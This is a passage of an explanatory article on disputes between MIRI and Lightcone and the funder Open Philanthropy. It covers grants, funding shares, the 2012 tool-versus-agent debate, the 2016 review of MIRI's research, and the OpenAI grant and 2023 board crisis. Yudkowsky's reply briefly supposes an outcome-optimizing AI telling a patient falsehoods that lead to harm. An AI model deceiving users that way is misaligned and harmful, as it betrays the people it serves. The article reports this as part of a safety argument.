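# Public disputes between rationalist AI safety leaders and effective altruist funders

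## The organizations, the people and the money

Rationalists and effective altruists built much of the field of AI safety, which tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Rationalists gathered around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and they worried about AI well before it was very capable. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can, and AI risk is one of their main causes, alongside global health and farm animal welfare. Many people belong to both groups, but the groups' leading institutions have quarrelled in public since 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, more recently, Lightcone Infrastructure represent the rationalist side. They have been at odds with Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work outside the AI companies, and Good Ventures, the foundation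 that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money.

The disputes concern how soon powerful AI will arrive, how likely it is to end in disaster, whether safety-minded people should work with the companies that build it, and what grantees can safely say about their funders. Some rationalists take these disputes as a sign that they form a separate movement. A sceptic can answer that insiders always magnify differences that look small from outside, and that the two groups share staff, readers and donors. Which view is right depends a good deal on who funded what.

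### The cast

MIRI is the older of the two rationalist organizations. Yudkowsky co-founded it, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Nate Soares became executive director in 2015 and is now president, and Malo Bourgon is chief executive. Rob Bensinger, who is listed under communications on MIRI's *Team* page, has carried on many of its public arguments. Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and residencies in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy funded Lightcone for years, which matters when reading anything Habryka has written about the funder.

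The funder's history starts at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, a software company, set up Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, then a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, to give away most of their wealth. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna describe an early conversation with Karnofsky about iodized salt as a turning point. A cheap additive prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability, and they wondered how many other problems could be solved as cheaply. GiveWell and Good Ventures began looking for such problems together, and in 2014 they named the project Open Philanthropy. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

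Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy through its first disputes with MIRI. Alexander Berger is now its chief executive. Two of its researchers also drew criticism. Ajeya Cotra wrote a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the probability that AI systems would take control against human wishes.

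Open Philanthropy funds a good part of the effective altruism movement but is distinct from it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among Open Philanthropy's grant recipients, alongside global health, animal rights and AI safety. A rationalist who attacks Open Philanthropy's forecasts therefore doesn't necessarily disagree with an effective altruist who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

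Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its director of communications explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history its people had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that outsiders thought the two were the same organization. By the time of the change, other donors had become significant. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from donors besides Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

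### How a grant worked

Open Philanthropy's staff choose what to fund, but other organizations provide the money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator finds a promising person or organization, has a first conversation and sends senior colleagues a short write-up. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, asking what the applicant would do with the money and how the plan would change with a larger or smaller sum. This takes the applicant around 20 hours. The investigator then argues for the grant in a longer write-up, and managers and leadership approve or reject it, often within two weeks. If they approve it, the recommendation goes to Good Ventures or another body that can legally pay, which carries out its own checks and makes the formal decision.

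The funder supervises grantees lightly after payment. Most owe no written report, and the investigator contacts them perhaps every six months. But renewing a grant requires a new investigation, so any consequences of a grantee's public criticism would mainly come then.

It is a useful simplification to say that Good Ventures pays for Open Philanthropy's grants. Helen Toner, who managed the logistics of the grants at the time, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that from mid-2015 most of them came out of a donor-advised fund. This is an account at a host charity, which takes advice on where the money should go but makes the final legal decision. Toner also described a "50/40/10 rule" that gave individual program officers some freedom. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grants by value. For up to another 40 percent, they only had to be able to imagine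 being persuaded, and the last 10 percent needed only some basic checks. Open Philanthropy could therefore make a grant that its senior staff doubted, so we can't infer from a grant or a refusal what the organization as a whole believed about the grantee's ideas.

In Open Philanthropy's first years, Good Ventures made the final decision on grants. According to an early post on Open Philanthropy's site, its staff might go to other donors if they and Good Ventures disagreed. As the sums grew, the couple behind Good Ventures, which had no full-time staff, came to rely almost completely on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Good Ventures reported that in 2023 it funded $575 million in grants recommended by Open Philanthropy and around $4 million in other areas of interest to the foundation, which means more than 99 percent of its giving that year followed Open Philanthropy's advice.

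Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5 percent of the grants its leadership conditionally approved were later funded, and that in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. The figure combines all the outside funders, and it leaves out any proposals that investigators dropped before approval because the donors would dislike them. Still, it supports what grantees generally understood until about 2023, that a grant approved by Open Philanthropy would be funded. That changed in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work, including Lightcone's.

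The donors helped govern the organization that advised them. According to a 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna and Moskovitz covered the organization's running costs as well as most of its grants. Tuna chaired both of its boards, and Moskovitz and Berger sat on both. The fourth seat went to Hassenfeld on one board and to Divesh Makan on the other. The staff had wide discretion, but the donors held half the seats on each board.

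### One donor's share of the field

*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had just helped to recommend grants for another fund, put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety money at more than half. More detailed figures now exist. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which a grant-making platform updates regularly, had these estimates in its edition of 1 November 2026:

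| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32 million | about $138 million |

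Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total. Its share falls to about 54 percent in 2026 because other donors are growing even faster. These shares are rough because some money appears in two rows, since Coefficient Giving also funds other grantmakers on the list, and because the 2026 column is mostly forecast. The table also leaves out what the AI companies spend on their own safety research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million the year before. With that figure, its 2025 share would still be about 69 percent.

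When one funder holds most of the money, its dislike of a project can decide whether the project exists, whereas an organization disliked by one of ten equal funders could go to the other nine. People thinking of starting something therefore have a reason to find out the main funder's tastes first, even if that funder never threatens anybody.

Although Coefficient Giving dominates funding in the field, an organization can still get all its money from other donors. For rationalist organizations, the main alternative has been the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019. The fund became less separate from Coefficient Giving in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. According to Manifund's figures, Moskovitz accounts for $29 million of the $63 million in that year's main round.

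### People and places in common

Luke Muehlhauser directed MIRI from 2011 to 2015, when its relations with the young effective altruism movement improved, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He then left for a research post at GiveWell, which still housed Open Philanthropy. In his farewell message in *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) promised to keep supporting MIRI "both financially and as a close advisor". An employee of the funder was therefore also a donor and adviser to an organization that the funder would later assess. MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) records that he and the rest of the board had unanimously backed Soares as his successor.

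Muehlhauser stayed at Open Philanthropy, where his biography describes him as the leader of its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. In 2026 he was one of two grantmakers who recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A former head of MIRI therefore helps decide where the largest funder's AI money goes. This could mean that MIRI's outlook had a sympathizer inside the funder, or equally that someone can know MIRI's case from the inside and still choose to work elsewhere. His move alone does not show which.

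The two sides also argue on the same forum. Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum ten days after taking over MIRI, in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*. A decade later, MIRI posted *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* there, which suggests that it expected some support from the forum's readers.

The latest example of overlap is Lightcone Commons, a program in which a panel of evaluators advises donors on grants. Habryka, by then one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics, announced it in July 2026. The evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares, and Moskovitz is one of the donors. The launch announcement gave a tentative figure of about $5 million from him for the first round, but the program's site no longer lists most amounts by donor.

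### What a quarrel can prove

An organization can be independent of a funder in at least three senses, and it may be independent in one but not the others. It is financially independent if it could survive without that funder's money. This can be checked against its budget, reserves and list of other donors, provided those donors are not passing on the same person's money. It is institutionally independent if it governs itself without the funder's people, which depends on who sits on the board and who picks the director. Open Philanthropy was not institutionally independent of Good Ventures in 2025, because the donors behind Good Ventures held half the seats on its boards. It is intellectually independent if it forms its views without deferring to the other side. This is much the hardest to observe, because two groups may agree either because one follows the other or because both read the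 same arguments years ago and found them convincing.

A public dispute between a grantee and a funder is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Grantees complain about funders they depend on, and the loudest complaints may come from those with nowhere else to go, because an organization with plenty of other money has little reason to care what one foundation thinks of it. People who share an outlook can also disagree on a single question. Yudkowsky and Cotra could differ by decades on when transformative AI would come and still agree that its arrival would be among the most important events in history, which most people at the time did not believe. Silence is also inconclusive, because it can come from dependence, agreement, or having other priorities.

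To interpret each of the eight disputes from 2012 to 2026, readers need to know who was paying whom at the time and what the critic lost by speaking out, in money or access. Criticism from a current grantee whose grant is up for renewal is stronger evidence of independent thinking than the same criticism from someone whose grant has already ended. The critic's losses can be hard to establish, since a funder may drop a critic for unrelated reasons and a grant that was never made leaves no record.

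The last thing to establish is whether either side changed course. A funder that revises a forecast or makes a grant after an attack has at least paid attention to the criticism, while a critic who softens after being refused a grant may have been influenced by something other than the funder's reasoning. Timing alone cannot show whether people were persuaded or pressured, because AI kept changing between 2012 and 2026, and people on both sides had reasons to change their minds that were unrelated to the other side.

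## Open Philanthropy's judgement of MIRI from 2012 to 2020

GiveWell started the earliest dispute, before Open Philanthropy existed. Its readers kept asking it to evaluate MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. GiveWell had kept to areas such as international aid until 2011, when it launched GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Open Philanthropy, to consider giving opportunities of any kind. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would still not recommend MIRI. He posted it only on LessWrong, on 11 May 2012, because he thought everyone who would care about it would see it there.

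Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments against MIRI, though GiveWell stood behind the refusal. Cari Tuna, one of the two future donors, commented on a draft before publication, as did Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic.

### The 2012 objections

Karnofsky understood MIRI to argue that within 20 to 100 years, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI would probably try to maximize a utility function, a score that ranks possible outcomes, and humans would be unable to stop it. Most utility functions would leave out nearly everything people value, so researchers must learn in advance how to write one that fits human wishes. MIRI called an AI with such a function "Friendly".

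Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe at more than 90 percent even if MIRI built its AI, had a formal argument that the AI was Friendly, and had that argument checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. The programmers might translate their values wrongly into mathematics, choose values with consequences they hadn't foreseen, or give the AI a faulty picture of the world. By MIRI's own reasoning, even a small error in any of these could be fatal. Karnofsky's estimate rested on a general belief that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

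Karnofsky's best-known objection was that MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that tricking the user would serve. More generally, Karnofsky wrote, an AI first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it has. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can choose to build a tool, and nearly all the software Karnofsky knew of already worked as one or easily could. He thought a tool with general intelligence might even help researchers solve the problem of Friendliness, with no motive to mislead them.

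MIRI's supporters had told Holden Karnofsky that an AI able to rewrite its own code would inevitably become an agent, and that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop. He also argued that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to win the race was unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security to stop them.

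He also thought MIRI's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialized programs to general intelligence. If specialized programs kept improving, they might transform the world before any AGI arrived and make earlier theory useless. In a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, he had compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He now thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He concluded that MIRI's work would most likely have no effect, but that any effect it did have would raise the risk of extinction, because it encouraged people to build agents.

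The rest of the post criticized MIRI as an organization. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw few achievements or endorsements to justify this. They spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, the organization lost $118,803 to theft. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund until a better option appeared, and argued that withholding it from MIRI would serve MIRI's own mission better than giving it.

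### The replies

After reading the draft, Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, said that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered by MIRI in writing. In the comments, he said that MIRI's recent improvements, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that "a gap in general rationality", not a lack of money, had held MIRI back.

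He conceded less on the substance. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks because people can copy and modify them cheaply, and that nothing guarantees they will do what we want. He thought this was enough to justify research now, whether or not AI advances in a sudden leap. Tools would not remove the danger, he argued, since six careful teams might build only tools and a seventh could still build an agent. He said MIRI had focused on building a movement because it had lacked the money and people for a serious research team.

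Yudkowsky's reply addressed only tool AI. He argued that "show the user a plan" sounds harmless in English, but a programmer has to turn it into mathematics, and the obvious versions go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is near and certain, and the patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If programmers reward good outcomes and not accurate beliefs, the system may tell people falsehoods that lead them to the outcome it scores highest. He also argued that users could not easily check the system's advice. If it gave them a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they would have to trust its prediction of how the protein folds.

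Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software, pointing out that cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without human approval. He argued that building a safe tool would require the same specialists as building a safe agent, so MIRI's work would not be wasted. He questioned Karnofsky's 90 percent chance of failure by asking how Karnofsky could know in advance what 100 brilliant checkers would miss, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

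Yudkowsky made a good case that calling something a tool doesn't make it safe. But a donor also needed to know whether MIRI's people were the specialists the problem required, and his reply offered little on that question. Karnofsky returned to it in his response, writing that donors can judge a narrow research group by its output. If MIRI's mission was to reduce AI risk by whatever means worked, however, they had to judge the whole team, and he would set the bar higher. Muehlhauser had listed MIRI's achievements, including Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and a popular Harry Potter story. Karnofsky had enjoyed them but did not think they were enough.

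### What Karnofsky took back

Karnofsky (2016) withdrew a central part of his 2012 case in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that an important topic would have experts, and that experts who ignored MIRI must have strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess was that those arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete objections. Then in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made arguments close to MIRI's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it drew a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher,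 agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving powerful AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher criticize the book by arguing that AI could be a tool. After a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

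Karnofsky partly gave up on his proposal to build AI as tools rather than agents, but he still saw some potential in it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. His proposal had also relied on transparent explanations, and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so his 2012 expectation that software would stay in tool form has not held up well.

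Karnofsky stood by other parts of his critique. He still thought that many effective altruists gave too little weight to feedback from the real world, and he did not retract his warning that a carefully verified Friendly AI would probably go wrong. But he credited MIRI with running itself better. In a summary on Open Philanthropy's blog on 6 September 2016, he said he had gone from being a sceptic of funding AI risk work to being an advocate of it. MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy the same day.

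### The 2016 review

Karnofsky had changed his mind about the problem, but it remained unclear whether MIRI's research would help solve it. Open Philanthropy found the research especially hard to judge and organized an unusually thorough review. The review concentrated on Agent Foundations, MIRI's highly theoretical agenda on designing reliable AI.

MIRI picked five pieces of work from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, partly to show what an extra researcher would add. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, who was by then one of its advisers.

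Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. They were an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, two papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, and an unpublished result called logical induction, which MIRI considered better than its older work. The other paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

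Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Amodei, all technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, divided up the four written works, with two of them reading each one. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed a presentation of it instead. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

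Open Philanthropy's reviewers generally found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unremarkable. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Opinions on Kosoy's draft were very mixed. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view of the total output as roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support.

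The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. So in 2016 the possibility that AI would arrive early counted against MIRI's research, whereas in later disputes MIRI's side accused the funder of expecting AI too late.

MIRI had predicted in writing that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had far more time for discussion with its staff. If that was right, the review couldn't distinguish good work from bad. But when a research group expects qualified readers to be unimpressed either way, it is very hard for any donor to find out whether the group is succeeding. Open Philanthropy knew of no compelling alternative to its method. It did see some reason to doubt its verdict, because Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other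 advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy recommended a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 grant its largest to date and said there was a strong chance of renewal.

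Yudkowsky's side has interpreted the size of the grant as a signal, and Open Philanthropy's own wording partly supports this. It thought there was a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It wanted to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing it enough to meet all its needs. The amount was also close to what it expected to give strong academic researchers in the field. But it rejected the maximum mainly because it had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

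Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making a grant at all. Its assessment might be wrong, and if MIRI's research was better than it looked, few other sources would pay for it. MIRI had written about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, and Open Philanthropy's advisers broadly agreed that this deserved some reward. MIRI was also starting a new agenda closer to mainstream machine learning, which might turn out better. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the large amount of time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

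MIRI's staff thought catastrophic accidents were more likely, and safety measures harder to get right, than most of the field did. Open Philanthropy also counted this in MIRI's favour, because it considered it useful for some people to concentrate on how the standard approaches might fail. However, it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk.

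The grant page is also relevant to whether the two groups were separate. Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community, and it listed MIRI's close agreement with its values among the reasons for the grant. MIRI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so they had a chance to object to the label, though this doesn't prove they accepted it.

MIRI could have survived without this money. It spent about $2 million a year, had more than that in reserve, and expected other donors to give $1.6 to $2 million in 2016.

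### The grants grow

Over the next three and a half years the grants became much larger.

| Awarded | Amount | Term | How Open Philanthropy arrived at the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgement, partly to signal its attitude |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including an addition that November | 2 years | Committee's combined judgement |
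| February 2020 | $7,703,750, including $1.46 million from another donor | 2 years | Committee's combined judgement |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that after two years it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth, and would need a stronger case to continue funding it, but it increased the grant after one year.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the 2017 increase. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic. The second was that it had made several more grants on AI risk by then, including a much larger one to OpenAI that year, so it worried less that a big grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

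After hearing from its technical advisers, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Karnofsky had rejected a different argument in 2012, that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation. Open Philanthropy still put a lot of weight on one anonymous review, and it acknowledged that it wouldn't normally make a comparable grant to a laboratory on that basis alone. It relied on the review because it already valued MIRI's history, distinctive views and commitment to the same goals.

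The later grants came with much less explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) named its Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the grant investigator, and the committee's members set the size by pooling their judgements. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons of the grant much as before and published no new assessment of MIRI's research with it. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), the same was true of the 2020 grant. Good Ventures paid $6,243,750 of that grant, and the rest came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy published far less of its reasoning for this grant, its largest to MIRI, than for its smallest.

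Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money while doubting its main research programme, which was consistent with the reasons it gave in 2016. It wanted to fund MIRI in case its own advisers were wrong, and to support a group that would keep looking for flaws in everyone else's approach. Neither reason required MIRI to win the technical argument. The committee may also have favoured MIRI because committee members came from the same movement and had known MIRI's people for years. The published reasons are too brief to rule this out.

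MIRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy grew faster than the funder's enthusiasm for its research. In 2016 MIRI expected to cover its costs without Open Philanthropy, so losing that support would only have slowed its growth. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant, together with about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

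In these years the detailed public criticism came mostly from the funder, so there is little evidence of whether MIRI would risk its funding by speaking out. Yudkowsky had no GiveWell recommendation to lose when he replied in 2012, because GiveWell had already refused to recommend MIRI. The risk was greater in late 2021, when he publicly attacked a forecast by Open Philanthropy staff. A two-year grant awarded in February 2020 would have run until early 2022, and MIRI had counted on it for its 2021 budget. Open Philanthropy had probably paid out most or all of the money by late 2021, but the next decision on renewing MIRI's funding was at most a few months away.

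## The OpenAI grant and the question of working with AI companies

In March 2017, seven months after giving MIRI $500,000, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that was trying to build the technology MIRI feared. OpenAI was then a non-profit, but it set up a commercial arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Many rationalists have held the grant against Open Philanthropy ever since. The argument has also widened to whether people who fear advanced AI should fund, advise or join the companies that build it.

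### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant after OpenAI's staff had reviewed the text. The grant was $10 million a year for three years in general support. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and much less from the work the money funded.

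Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a laboratory that was openly working toward transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, clearly qualified. It reasoned that safety researchers would need to work in such laboratories, and that a leading laboratory's support would make their field more respectable. It also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence over events than groups working only on reducing risk. The prospect of early transformative AI therefore counted in favour of OpenAI, although it had counted against MIRI's research in 2016.

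Another reason, largely unrelated to research, was that Open Philanthropy was wary of supplying too much of any organization's budget. OpenAI had other rich backers, so even $30 million was an acceptable share. A rule like this tends to direct the largest grants to groups that need them less because they already have other funding.

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasized distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought laboratories might have to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, and it described OpenAI's leaders as highly "value-aligned" with it.

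Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both men had helped review MIRI's research the year before. Open Philanthropy considered its informal relationships with OpenAI's staff an advantage because they would make communication easier. It also consulted other laboratories and safety groups. Some of the people best placed to tell Karnofsky that the grant was a bad bet worked for OpenAI, though this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's reasons were insincere.

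### What the money bought

Some observers thought the board seat was a bargain, since the $30 million grant was about 3 percent of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had promised. Ben Hoffman, a rationalist blogger, disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he added that OpenAI presented ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, and so drew attention and money away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly.

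One reader replied that OpenAI had to compete for expensive machine learning researchers, while MIRI's mathematicians were cheaper, so OpenAI could do more with a large sum. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had said it was buying influence, and asked why, if money wasn't scarce, it didn't also give MIRI as much as MIRI could use. It didn't partly because it still doubted MIRI's research.

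Other critics think the grant sped up AI. Moskovitz disputed this on the Effective Altruism Forum. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without Open Philanthropy, and thought it would more likely have gone to investors and created its for-profit company earlier than 2019. He remembered Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, offering a friendly invitation to join in, without pressure to close a deal, and he hoped that taking part had slowed things down. His critics answered that without the grant, OpenAI would realistically have had less money and run fewer expensive experiments before it had to impress an investor.

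OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of around $32 million. The grant, spread evenly at $10 million a year, would have covered nearly a third of that. The money was therefore significant, even if other donors might have replaced it. This weakens Hoffman's inference that OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement, though the endorsement may still have been worth a lot.

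MIRI's reaction became public only in April 2026, when Bensinger wrote during an argument about Anthropic that MIRI had privately voiced early scepticism of OpenAI. He said people had told MIRI that it was crucial to support OpenAI co-founders Altman and Elon Musk because Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was untrustworthy. He called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI "a disaster".

He did not name the people who gave this advice, and he was in the middle of a quarrel, recalling conversations from about a decade earlier. If he remembered correctly, MIRI had reached its own view but mostly kept it private while Open Philanthropy was becoming its largest supporter. MIRI may have feared for its funding, or not wanted a public fight with people it knew.

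### From the board seat to the crisis of November 2023

Karnofsky's seat gave him real influence at first. When Musk left the board in early 2018, Karnofsky was one of only four directors OpenAI listed. By the end of 2020 there were eight. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them, but that he was unsure how much he could legally disclose. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but outsiders still have little evidence for judging whether it did.

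In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructed what happened next from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky resigned from the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was building Anthropic, a competitor, with her brother. OpenAI (2021) had announced Helen Toner's appointment to the board that September. Toner had once managed grant logistics at Open Philanthropy and was now at Georgetown University. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her for his seat. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy's claim to the seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but could not appoint her.

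On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. The others were Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's main investor, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board. In video testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later said she had been "cautiously optimistic" when she joined in 2018.

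*Fortune* (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Toner (2023) denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work and said it was concerned about its ability to supervise the company. In a later interview, described by Hetzner (2024) in *Fortune*, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty.

Open Philanthropy had bet that a board seat would give it influence when it mattered. By the time of the crisis, it no longer had one. The directors had the kind of formal power it had hoped to share, but they could not enforce their decision because the staff and the main investor could take the company's value elsewhere.

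The crisis was an imperfect test of whether the board could stop a dangerous model because, if Toner was right, the board never tried to stop one. Loeber thought chance also played a part, because three directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them. He argued that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed. Even so, a board that cannot remove an executive it distrusts would probably struggle to withhold the company's most valuable product.

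### MIRI's case against going inside

MIRI did not always think the companies were beyond help. It began in 2000 as an attempt to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided he was wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem. Until recently, its main hope was that somebody would solve alignment in time. But in December 2020, Soares reported that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

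On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but he was serious about the pessimism. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish summarized Yudkowsky as claiming that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a workable plan for alignment, and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival, ideally by thinking of it as dying with more dignity. Ladish found this framing demotivating and preferred to look for ways humanity could still survive.

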